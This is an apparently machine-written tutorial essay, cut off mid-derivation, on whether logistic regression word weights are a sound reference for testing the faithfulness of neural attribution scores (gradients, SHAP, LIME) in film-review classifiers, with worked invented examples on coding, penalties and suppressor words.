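# Comparing logistic regression word weights with neural attribution scores as a test of faithfulness

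## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to test

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, or favourable or unfavourable for a film review. The usual way to build one is supervised learning, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. People label a collection of texts by hand, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as closely as possible.

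Logistic regression is one of the simpler algorithms for classifying reviews. In its word-level form, the inputs are the words present in a text, and training gives each word a single weight. To classify a review, the program adds the weights of its words and a constant, then converts the sum into a probability. The sum is the log-odds of a favourable review, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the review is favourable and the probability that it isn't. A word's weight is therefore the change in the log-odds when that word's input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. If *great* has a weight of 2.0, *slow* has a weight of −0.8 and the constant is zero, a review containing only those two words has log-odds of 1.2, or about a 77% probability of being favourable. The calculation ignores word order and is simple enough to check by hand.

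Neural networks are harder to interpret than logistic regression. Jurafsky and Martin remark that one can view a neural network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of one another, but the upper layers receive mixtures of the outputs below them instead of individual words. The network therefore has no single number that gives the effect of *great*, which may raise one review's score ("great fun") and lower another's ("great, another sequel").

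An attribution score is a method's estimate of how much one word in one text contributes to the network's output. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) groups attribution methods by how they produce this score. Gradient methods measure how steeply the output responds to small changes in the input, perturbation methods alter or remove words and record how the output changes, and simplification methods fit a simpler model around the one text in question. Zaman and Belinkov applied several methods to translations of the same sentences, reasoning that a sound method should single out corresponding words in both languages. The average correlation between languages was 0.04 for LIME, a simplification method, and 0.72 for the best variant of a gradient method.

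There is good reason to check attribution scores against another method, and logistic regression is an easy one to use. It can learn from the same reviews, and it gives each word a single signed weight that can be read directly from the model. If the two lists agree, the attribution method may seem to have found what the network relies on.

### Six words from a film-review classifier

The numbers in the table are invented. The weights come from a word-level logistic regression trained on labelled film reviews. The scores come from a neural network trained on the same labels, with each word's attribution scores averaged over many reviews. (Combining a word's scores over many texts into one score is called aggregation.) Positive numbers point towards a favourable review.

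| Word | Regression weight | Mean attribution score |
|---|---:|---:|
| great | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| good | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| plot | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| the | −0.1 | 0.03 |
| slow | −0.8 | −0.25 |
| awful | −2.2 | −0.55 |

The columns are in different units, so the gap between 2.0 and 0.60 means nothing by itself. In both columns, *great* and *good* have the highest values, *slow* and *awful* have the lowest, and these four opinion words have much larger magnitudes than the other two words. The mismatches look minor. *Plot* and *the* each have opposite signs in the two columns, and the largest magnitude belongs to *awful* in one column and *great* in the other. Most people would call this good agreement, but that leaves open what it proves about the network.

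### Faithfulness and plausibility

The check is supposed to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes from its input. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. The six attribution scores above are highly plausible because people would expect *great* and *awful* to matter in a film review and *the* not to, even without having seen the network.

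Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that it is dangerous to confuse plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For example, a judge might receive a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst possible outcome. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, even though none of the highlights would reflect what the model did.

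From this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation's quality or human-provided labels. A model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and the correct label shows only what the model *should* have done. A logistic regression trained on the correct labels arguably brings them into the test indirectly.

It would be easier to hold people to this rule if there were an agreed alternative. There isn't. *Faithfulness* remains "an open validation problem" in the words of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models: researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, and the verdicts can vary with the task and the model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation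 Faithfulness*, make the problem precise with three established tests:

- *Comprehensiveness* deletes the words that the explanation marks as important and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour.
- *Sufficiency* keeps only those words and deletes the rest. Here a small fall counts in its favour.
- *Infidelity* disturbs the input in many ways and measures the squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. A small gap is good.

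Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle what exactly it claims about the model or which changes to the input bear on that claim, not because the measurements are faulty. In their view, whoever runs a test therefore has to justify those choices for the use at hand.

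Using regression weights as the standard is also a decision about what the explanation should match, even though the weights look definite by comparison. People who make that decision can mean three different things by it.

### Three versions of the check

In the same-model test, the logistic regression is the model being explained, and attribution scores are checked against what it is known to compute. The design is sensible, and *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) uses it outside text. The model it explains is a logistic regression that predicts whether a face is labelled attractive from attributes such as youth and heavy makeup. This model was chosen because its decision rule can be inspected. For text, SHAP, a popular attribution library, includes a worked example in its documentation called *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic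 Regression*. A logistic regression classifies 5,000 held-out reviews with 85% accuracy, and SHAP then computes attribution scores for that same regression.

Even for a logistic regression, there is disagreement about which numbers an attribution method should recover. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, built a benchmark for attribution methods that includes logistic regressions among the models to explain. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that the benchmark treats the regression's coefficients as the ideal explanation of every data point, whatever values its features take, which favours methods such as LIME and gradients that can recover the coefficients exactly. The objection is a strong one, because a method that reports contributions shouldn't score lower for failing to report weights. A word's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in a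 given text and a stated baseline, so it can vary between texts even though the weight is fixed. Both sides accept that a known model provides a correct answer, and disagree only about how to derive it. A good result on a logistic regression still doesn't establish that the method works as well on a network, where words interact.

The film-review table shows the separate-model comparison. The logistic regression is trained on the same labels as the network but independently of it, and the word weights that best predict those labels serve as the reference for judging the attribution scores. This is the most common reading of the check, but it has the weakest link to faithfulness of the three because the network plays no part in producing the reference weights.

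Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, gives a recent example in which the explanations are prose instead of scores. The language model DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 film reviews, along with news articles and encyclopedia-style entries, and wrote a justification for each label. Patil separately trained logistic regressions on the same datasets, picked out the words with the strongest contributions in each text, and counted how many appeared in the justification. He calls the regression an "external lexical evidence baseline" and cautions that overlap with it is not direct evidence of faithfulness to the language model's internal reasoning. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, were similarly cautious when they compared linear classifiers, tree-based models and neural networks. They described how similar the important words were across models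 without judging which explanation was good.

A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the network's outputs instead of the true labels. If the surrogate is a logistic regression, the test compares the attribution scores with the word weights that best imitate the network. How well the surrogate imitates the network can also be measured, and Jacovi and Goldberg report the term *fidelity* for the degree to which an explanation model reproduces the original model's decisions. LIME fits a surrogate to the neighbourhood of a single text. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes a similar comparison by Ding and Koehn, who computed importance scores for a model and for a smaller model trained to mimic it, and compared the two sets. Both sets are attribution scores, so the comparison lacks the readable weights that make logistic regression attractive.

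Suppose the network in the invented example has wrongly learned to treat *slow* as a sign of a favourable review. A good surrogate would give *slow* a positive weight, because it is trained on the network's predictions. The separate model, a regression trained on the labels, would still give it a weight of −0.8. An attribution method that correctly showed how the network uses *slow* would therefore agree with the surrogate and disagree with the separate model. A test that used the separate model's weights as the reference would count this correct attribution as an error.

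### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The separate-model comparison involves two different things that people want from a list of important words. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Generalizable and Interpretable Lexica*, call them "explaining the model" and "explaining the world". Their example is a line from a restaurant review that calls the food pretty and tasty and ends in an exclamation mark. One network might put most of its attention on *and*, while another might give the highest attribution scores to *food* and the exclamation mark. A hand-made list of positive words would contain *pretty* and *tasty*. A psychologist would want that kind of list, and Geng and colleagues set out to build such lists, but it may be a poor account of either network. Camburu makes the same distinction in a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reproduces: faithfulness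 concerns the model's decision process and should not be confused with giving the true grounds for solving the task.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that these two aims can require different attributions even for linear models, where every weight is visible. The paper compares two ways of computing Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a model's output among its inputs. The first breaks the links between an input and the others, while the second lets an input share the credit of inputs it correlates with. In a linear model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the first way gave body mass index no credit. The second gave it some, because it correlates with inputs that the model did use.

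Which way is better depends on what the person needs to know. A rejected loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model. When Chen and colleagues reset loan applicants' highest-ranked inputs to average values, the predicted log-odds of default fell far more with the first ranking than with the second. A cancer biologist cares much more about the genes than about the model. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second ranking recovered more of the 40.

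Logistic regression weights can both explain a model and describe data, which causes much of the confusion. They describe the regression itself exactly. Jurafsky and Martin point out that researchers also use logistic regression to test hypotheses about data, for example whether words such as *no* and *never* go with negative reviews after controlling for genre or length. Used this way, a weight is an approximate finding about reviews because, as Chen and colleagues note, many different models may represent the same data equally well. The choice of fitting method also affects whether the weight is spread across correlated inputs or placed mostly on one. The weights do not describe a neural network that someone else trained, so the 2.0 next to *great* does not measure how that network uses the word.

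Agarwal and colleagues give a clear example of what can go wrong. The true labels depend only on features A and B, but features C and D are correlated with A and B. A model trained on this data may base its predictions on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly attributes the predictions to C and D will then look wrong when checked against A and B. Using a reference regression that puts its weight on A and B would lead to the same wrong conclusion, however well the regression had learned the labels.

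## The word weights of a logistic regression

Every step between the raw text and the finished weights of a reference regression affects what the weights mean. The first step is tokenising, in which a program cuts each review into words and applies rules for which strings count as the same word. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, trained a regression of this kind to predict from abstracts which biomedical papers would attract many citations. They removed most punctuation, lowercased the text and reduced words to their root forms. On film reviews, those rules would merge *slow* with *slower* and drop the exclamation mark from "great!".

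The program then builds a table with one row per review and one column per word in the vocabulary. Presence coding, which Dvořáčková and colleagues used, puts a 1 in the cell if the review contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. Count coding enters the number of times the word occurs. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies the word's frequency in the review by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) gives a common variant in which frequency is the word's share of the text and the factor is ln(1/df), where df is the share of documents that contain the word.

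If $x_{ij}$ is the entry for word $j$ in review $i$, the regression computes the probability $p_i$ of a favourable review from

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

where $b$ is the constant and $w_j$ the word's weight. With presence coding, adding a word to a review multiplies the odds by $e^{w_j}$, so a weight of 2.0 for *great* multiplies them by about 7.4. Training looks for the constant and weights that minimise a penalised loss:

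$$-\sum_i \left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda\, P(w)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. The sum is large when the regression gives low probabilities to the correct labels. $P(w)$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values.

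At the minimum with an L2 penalty, every word satisfies

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_{ij} = 2\lambda w_j$$

With presence coding, the left side is the number of favourable reviews that contain the word, minus the number that the regression predicts. Without a penalty, the two numbers are equal for every word. The weight of *great* is the value that makes them equal given the weights of all the other words, so it depends on which other words are in the vocabulary.

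### How the input coding changes the ranking

Suppose the six invented weights from the film-review example came from presence coding, and we then multiply each column by its ln(1/df) factor. The document shares (df) are also invented. This leaves out the term-frequency half of TF-IDF to keep the arithmetic short. If a column's entries become three times as large, its weight must be one third as large to have the same effect.

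| Word | Reviews with the word | Presence weight | ln(1/df) | Rescaled weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| great | 20% | 2.0 | 1.61 | 1.24 |
| good | 40% | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| plot | 50% | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| the | 99% | −0.1 | 0.01 | −9.95 |
| slow | 10% | −0.8 | 2.30 | −0.35 |
| awful | 5% | −2.2 | 3.00 | −0.73 |

Both lists of weights describe the same classifier and give every review the same probability, but they rank the words very differently. *Awful* has the largest magnitude with presence coding and only the fourth largest after rescaling, while *the* moves from joint last to first. Each word's contribution to a review stays the same, which is one argument for comparing contributions instead of weights.

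A penalised fit wouldn't keep a weight of −9.95, because the penalty would far outweigh the tiny gain in accuracy. Refitting on TF-IDF inputs therefore changes the classifier as well as the units of its weights. With count inputs, each weight is the change in log-odds for one more occurrence of the word. A second *great* then moves the log-odds as far as the first did, and a very small weight on *the* can add up over forty occurrences.

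### Penalties, rare words and the vocabulary

Without a penalty, training never settles on a finite weight for a word that occurs only in favourable or only in unfavourable reviews. If *turgid* occurs in three reviews and all three are unfavourable, lowering its weight always reduces the loss, so the weight tends to minus infinity. An L2 penalty prevents this. The equation above implies that the weight of a word found in $n$ reviews can't be further than $n/2\lambda$ from zero, so with $\lambda = 5$ the weight of *turgid* stays within 0.3 of zero. An L1 penalty gives a weight of exactly zero to any word that occurs in fewer than $\lambda$ reviews. Rare words like this therefore rank at the top of a list sorted by size of weight when there is no penalty, and near the bottom when there is one. A network that learned the meaning of *turgid* from other text before it processed any film reviews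 may well rely on the word heavily.

Words that occur together cause a different problem. Suppose *tour* and *force* appear only in the phrase "tour de force", so their columns are identical, and their best combined weight is 1.2. The L2 penalty is lowest when each word gets 0.6, because 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, while giving one word all the weight makes it 1.2² = 1.44. The L1 penalty is 1.2 however the two words share the weight. In real reviews one word sometimes appears without the other, and an L1 fit then tends to keep the slightly better predictor and set the other word's weight to zero. If an attribution method gives both words the same score, it will agree with the L2 list and disagree with the L1 list, even though the network is the same in both comparisons.

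Many people deal with rare words by dropping everything below a minimum frequency. Monroe and colleagues object that a threshold removes the worst cases but leaves the underlying problem, because the most extreme scores then belong to words that barely pass it. Their example is the list of baby names in the book *Freakonomics* that signal highly educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and they suspect that the names on the list occurred ten times or not many more. They also object to deleting very common words. A standard list of words to delete would remove *her* from Senate speeches about abortion, where it almost certainly has political content, and could easily remove *not* from film reviews. Deleting a word also changes the remaining words' weights, because part of its weight shifts to the words that usually accompany it.

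### More than two classes

With three labels, such as favourable, mixed and unfavourable, the usual model has a separate weight for each word under each label, and only the differences between a word's weights affect the probabilities. For *great*, the weights 2.0, 1.0 and 0 give the same predictions as 1.0, 0 and −1.0. Software that fixes the unfavourable class at zero will report the first set. An L2 penalty on all three classes leads to the second, in which the weights average zero. Fitting a separate yes-or-no regression for each label gives yet another set of weights.

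Two-class models can also have this looseness. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, implemented a logistic regression as a small network with two outputs, and had to subtract one output's weights from the other's to get a single list. The attribution scores need to refer to the same contrast as the weights. Otherwise the scores may explain "favourable rather than mixed" while the weights refer to "favourable rather than anything else". Jacobs-Harukawa (2022), in *Learning from Machines*, similarly points out that, in the advertisements of eleven Democratic presidential candidates, the features that characterise a campaign depend on the campaigns it is compared with.

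### How well the weights reproduce themselves

A bootstrap check estimates how much the weights depend on the particular reviews in the sample. It draws as many reviews as the collection contains, with replacement, so some reviews appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the regression with the same coding, vocabulary and penalty, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the weight of *slow* runs from −1.5 to 0.1 across the refits, its rank is unreliable. The weights of words found in only a few reviews need careful interpretation, because a word that occurs in three reviews will be missing from about 5% of the draws.

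The resampling unit also matters. In a presentation on a model that places politicians between government and opposition, Benoit warns that the usual standard errors are probably too small because they treat the words in a text as independent. He resamples whole sentences instead. For film reviews, the natural unit is at least the whole review, and perhaps all the reviews of one film, which share actors' names and plot words.

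A quicker, split-half check divides the reviews at random into two halves, fits a regression on each and correlates the two lists of weights, preferably over many random divisions. Because each regression gets only half the data, the correlation $r$ understates the reliability of the full list. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, roughly corrects for this and would turn 0.60 into 0.75. The correction is only a guide because the formula comes from test scores that add up many items, and penalised weights behave differently. Low reliability limits how closely any attribution scores can match the weights.

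There is some evidence that weights are less reliable than simpler scores. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, fitted logistic regressions to 100 simulated sets of brain recordings. The weights varied much more across sets than scores based on covariance did. Each set had a new noise structure, so weights fitted to repeated samples from a single collection of reviews would probably vary less. But some of the most misleading weights, on recording channels that contained no signal, were also highly stable, so resampling would not have revealed the problem.

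### Suppressor words

Haufe and colleagues explain such weights with a very small example. One channel records $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the signal of interest and $d$ is a distractor such as a heartbeat. Another channel records only the distractor, so $x_2 = d$. The target is $y = s$, and $s$ and $d$ are independent. Any linear prediction has the form

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = w_1 s + (w_1 + w_2)\,d$$

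This equals $s$ for every value of the distractor only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second channel is independent of the target, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as that of the channel with the signal. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor, because the model uses it to cancel noise in another input.

The weight of a suppressor can have either sign and almost any size. If $x_2$ picked up the distractor at half strength, its weight would have to be −2. Haufe and colleagues construct a case where the best weights are both positive, in the ratio 1 to 2, and the uninformative channel gets the larger one.

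The result also holds for classification. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes two classes with normally distributed noise, where the log-odds are exactly linear in the inputs. Only $x_1$ differs between the classes. The best weights satisfy $w_2/w_1 = -c\,s_1/s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two inputs (not the signal above) and $c$ is the correlation between the two noise terms. The suppressor, $x_2$, gets a weight of zero only if the noise is uncorrelated.

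In film reviews, length can act as the distractor. In an example with invented numbers, there are four equally common kinds of review, and we count how often two words appear in each. Short reviews have 100 words and long ones have 200.

| Review | *great* | *the* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short, unfavourable | 1 | 10 |
| Short, favourable | 2 | 10 |
| Long, unfavourable | 2 | 20 |
| Long, favourable | 3 | 20 |

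On its own, the count of *the* is unrelated to the label, since half the short reviews and half the long ones are favourable. The count of *great* is informative but ambiguous, because a review with two occurrences could be short and favourable or long and unfavourable. Subtracting a tenth of the count of *the* from the count of *great* gives 0 for every unfavourable review and 1 for every favourable one, so a regression on both counts will give *the* a negative weight. (The classes are perfectly separable, so the weights stay finite only with a penalty. An L2 penalty changes their exact ratio but leaves the weight of *the* negative.) Someone who read the list of weights would wrongly conclude that *the* is a mark of bad reviews.

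Dividing the counts by the length of the review removes the problem in this example, since *the* then makes up 10% of every review. This works because length is the only distractor and the person fitting the model knows about it. With presence coding, any word more likely to appear in long reviews can become a suppressor. The 2021 paper by Wilming and colleagues gives a medical example in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, although both get the disease equally often. A model that subtracts the sex-specific level diagnoses better, but a doctor who sees the weight on sex may mistake sex for a risk factor.

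Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the input and the regression's output. In their small example the output is $s$, which has zero covariance with $x_2$, and in the review example *the* also gets zero. They tested this on the simulated recordings, which had 64 channels and a known pattern of signal. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2, while the covariance scores reached 0.96 to 0.99. A penalty helps, but the penalised regressions still put large weights on channels with no signal. The test was harsh because the distractor made up 60% of the data and the signal only 10%, and suppressors may not be as strong in film reviews.

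Another possible remedy is to decorrelate the inputs before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether this makes attribution scores more accurate. The method is awkward for text because each decorrelated input is a mixture of words, so its weight no longer belongs to a single word.

### Are attributions to suppressors wrong?

The 2021 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues tested whether attribution methods avoid giving credit to suppressors. They generated small images in which some pixels contained signal, some contained only a distractor and all contained noise. They then trained unpenalised logistic regressions to classify the images. LIME scored only about 0.6 at separating the signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP did moderately well, and covariance scores were nearly perfect on the clearest data. A 2025 paper,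 *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, also treats credit given to suppressors as a false positive.

That verdict depends on Wilming and colleagues' definition of importance, which requires an important input to be statistically associated with the target in the data. A method that gives *the* a negative score for the regression on review counts is still faithful, because that regression does subtract something for each *the*. *Feature salience* (2026) accepts that a suppressor may get high importance because it is useful to the model, but warns that attribution scores alone can't distinguish this from reliance on a misleading shortcut.

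Deleting the input doesn't resolve the disagreement either. In their 2023 two-class example, Wilming and colleagues show that removing the suppressor increases the model's error, so a deletion test also counts it as important. They present this as a weakness of deletion tests, but it seems more like the correct result if the goal is to learn what the model uses.

In the separate-model comparison, a word can also be a suppressor in the regression but not in the network. The network may correct for length in some other way, so the regression's negative weight on *the* may have no counterpart in the network.

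### Other scores that could serve as the reference

A simpler reference would ignore the regression and measure how strongly each word goes with the label. Several formulas do this, and they disagree with one another. In another invented illustration, half of all reviews are favourable:

| Word | Reviews with the word | Favourable among them | Covariance | Correlation | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
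| good | 40% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| awful | 5% | 10% | −0.02 | −0.18 | −2.28 |

Covariance favours common words, so *good* scores twice as high as *awful*. Correlation divides out the variability of the word and the label, so the two words score nearly the same. The log-odds ratio compares the odds of a favourable review with and without the word, regardless of frequency, and gives *awful* a much higher score. Correlation also has a weakness when the inputs are noisy. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, its match to the true pattern was limited to 0.87 because the correlation dropped sharply wherever the signal and the distractor overlapped.

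A word that has no association with the label gets no credit under any of these scores, so a suppressor scores close to zero in a large enough sample. However, each word is scored in isolation. If *director* often appears near *great*, it will get a favourable score even when it adds nothing, whereas a regression can give it a weight near zero. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which one-at-a-time scores miss information that inputs carry jointly but none carries alone.

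The log-odds ratio has trouble with rare words, as Monroe and colleagues found when they compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate of 1999–2000. The most extreme scores went to obscure words, including forms of *bankruptcy* and *Chinese*. Their solution starts by adding an imaginary count $\alpha_w$ to the real count of each word, which is what the term "Dirichlet prior" amounts to here. With favourable and unfavourable reviews in place of the two parties, the score is

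$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_w^F+\alpha_w}{n^F+\alpha_0-y_w^F-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y_w^U+\alpha_w}{n^U+\alpha_0-y_w^U-\alpha_w}$$

where $y_w^F$ is the number of times the word occurs in favourable reviews, $n^F$ is the total number of words in those reviews, $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the imaginary counts, and $U$ marks the unfavourable reviews. The variance of $\delta_w$ is roughly $1/(y_w^F+\alpha_w) + 1/(y_w^U+\alpha_w)$. Dividing $\delta_w$ by the square root of that variance gives a z-score, which is high only when the difference is large compared with its uncertainty.

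Suppose the two groups contain equally many words and every $\alpha_w$ is 0.5. *Awful* occurs 4 times in favourable reviews and 40 times in unfavourable ones, while *turgid* occurs 0 and 3 times. Their log-odds ratios are close, at −2.2 and −1.9, but their z-scores are −4.4 and −1.3, so ranking by z-score moves *turgid* well down the list.

Equal imaginary counts still left words such as *the* and *of* too prominent in the Senate data. Monroe and colleagues then made each $\alpha_w$ proportional to the word's frequency in Senate speeches on all topics, which pulls common words more strongly towards zero. Five function words, including *the* and *not*, left the Republican top twenty, and words such as *infant* and *brutal* replaced them. The z-score combines the size of a difference with the amount of evidence for it, which is a drawback in a reference for attribution scores. Doubling the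 collection while keeping every word's share the same would raise all the z-scores by about 40%, though the reviews would be no more distinct.

Researchers can also construct texts so that they know in advance which words are associated with the label. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote female, male and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, changing only the gendered words. Only those words are associated with the label, so they provide a reference list without fitting a model. Wilming and colleagues don't expect any attribution method to match the list perfectly.

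Monroe and colleagues reject classifier weights as word scores because classifiers predict a senator's party from words, when in fact senators choose their words because of their party. This is a good reason to prefer their score for describing speeches or reviews, but it matters much less in a test of faithfulness, because the neural network also predicts labels from words. Regression weights are unstable, but they at least come from a model that performs the same task as the network. When Jacobs-Harukawa ranked words in campaign advertisements by their attribution scores from BERT, a pretrained language model, the ranking correlated relatively weakly with those of established word-scoring methods, even though the top words suggested similar themes.

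## Attribution scores, and what they equal when the model is linear

An attribution method computes scores from a trained model, a text and an output to explain, such as the log-odds of a favourable review. When the model is a word-level logistic regression, short formulas give the scores, which are weights for some methods and contributions for others.

### Six methods and their linear formulas

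Let $f(x)$ be the model's output and $x_i$ the input for word $i$, here the number of times the word occurs. When the output is the log-odds of a logistic regression, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$.

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to one input, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. When the output is the log-odds, the gradient equals the word weight $w_i$ in every text, even if the text doesn't contain that word.

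Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the word's value, which gives $w_i x_i$. This is the word's contribution measured from a baseline of zero, and an absent word gets a score of zero.

Integrated gradients allow for slopes that change from one text to another. The method needs a baseline text $x'$, often an empty one, and averages the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual text:

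$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) splits this expression into an "input anomaly", the difference from the baseline, and a signed average derivative. In a linear model the derivative is $w_i$ all along the line, so the score is $w_i(x_i - x_i')$. The word scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

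SHAP scores each word by its Shapley value. It starts with every word's value hidden and reveals the values one at a time, filling in the hidden ones from a background sample of other texts. A word's score is the change in the average output when its value is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In a linear model, revealing word $i$ replaces its mean value with its actual value, whatever the order, so the score is $w_i(x_i - \text{mean}_i)$. This holds if SHAP fills in hidden values independently of the revealed ones, so that correlated words don't share credit.

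Leave-one-word-out deletes a word and records how much the output drops. Deleting every occurrence gives $w_i x_i$. Deleting a single occurrence gives $w_i$ with count coding, but with presence coding it gives zero if the word occurs twice, because the word is still present.

LIME takes more steps, which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes in detail. For a review with $d$ distinct words, LIME draws a random number between 1 and $d$, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 shortened reviews and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which words remain, giving more weight to reviews that lost few words. The regression coefficients are the LIME scores.

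Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge as the number of shortened reviews grows, and that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each. If a model's output is 1 when a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. LIME therefore gives word $i$ a score of $w_i x_i$ for the log-odds of a logistic regression on word counts, because deleting a word removes its whole contribution.

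Their result for linear models concerns normalised TF-IDF, in which the program rescales each review's entries so that their squares add up to one. Here the LIME score is approximately

$$1.36 \times w_i \times \text{(the word's TF-IDF value in the text)}$$

The factor is above 1 because deleting some words increases the rescaled entries of the others. It is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The derivation assumes that all shortened reviews carry equal weight and that no single word dominates the text. Even so, 100 runs of LIME with its default settings on a text of 29 distinct words gave scores very close to those the formula predicts. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) applies a similar analysis to FRED, which searches for the most important subset of words. On a linear TF-IDF model, FRED first picks the words with the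 largest product of coefficient and inverse document frequency.

LIME's scores can change with its bandwidth, which controls how quickly a shortened review's weight falls as LIME removes more words. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the score of the word *came* is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

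### One review, scored by each method

Suppose the invented film-review weights now apply to word counts. A review contains *good* twice, *the* 12 times and *great* zero times. We ignore its other words to keep the sums short. The average counts are also invented, and they describe a different collection from the document shares given earlier.

| | great | good | the |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count in this review | 0 | 2 | 12 |
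| Average count | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Gradient (the weight) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Leave-one-word-out, all occurrences | 0 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| LIME | no score | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| SHAP | −0.2 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

All the rows of scores are correct for this regression, but they rank the words differently. *Great* has the largest weight, but integrated gradients give it zero because it doesn't appear in the review. *The* has a tiny weight but comes second in magnitude under integrated gradients, because its twelve occurrences add up to −1.2. SHAP gives it only −0.2, since the average review contains ten occurrences.

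The SHAP score for *great* is negative although its weight is positive. The average review contains 0.1 occurrences of *great* and this one contains none, which lowers its log-odds by 0.2 relative to the average. The three SHAP scores add up to 1.3. Taking the constant as zero, this is the difference between the log-odds of this review (0.8) and those of a review with average counts (−0.5).

We can use the weight of the word *great* to predict what would happen if the reviewer added it, and the contributions to explain why this review got 0.8. Faithful scores can therefore rank words differently from the weights, and the two can have a low correlation even if the attribution method has no error. It is fairer to compare contributions with contributions, both calculated from the same baseline.

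### Log-odds and probabilities

The formulas above are for the log-odds, but much attribution software computes scores for the probability by default. The probability $p(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ flattens at both ends, so the same change in the log-odds $z$ changes the probability less for a review the model already classifies confidently.

For the gradient, the change of scale multiplies every weight by $p(1-p)$. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) reports results for individual cases that show this. The gradients are all about 0.052 times the weights for the first test note in a regression that detects forged banknotes, and about 0.19 times the weights for the first patient in one that predicts diabetes.

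Integrated gradients on the probability also multiply every contribution in a text by a single factor. If the baseline has log-odds $z_0$ and the text has log-odds $z$, the log-odds move in a straight line between them, and the average slope of the probability is

$$\int_0^1 p'\big(z_0+\alpha(z-z_0)\big)\,d\alpha = \frac{p(z)-p(z_0)}{z-z_0}$$

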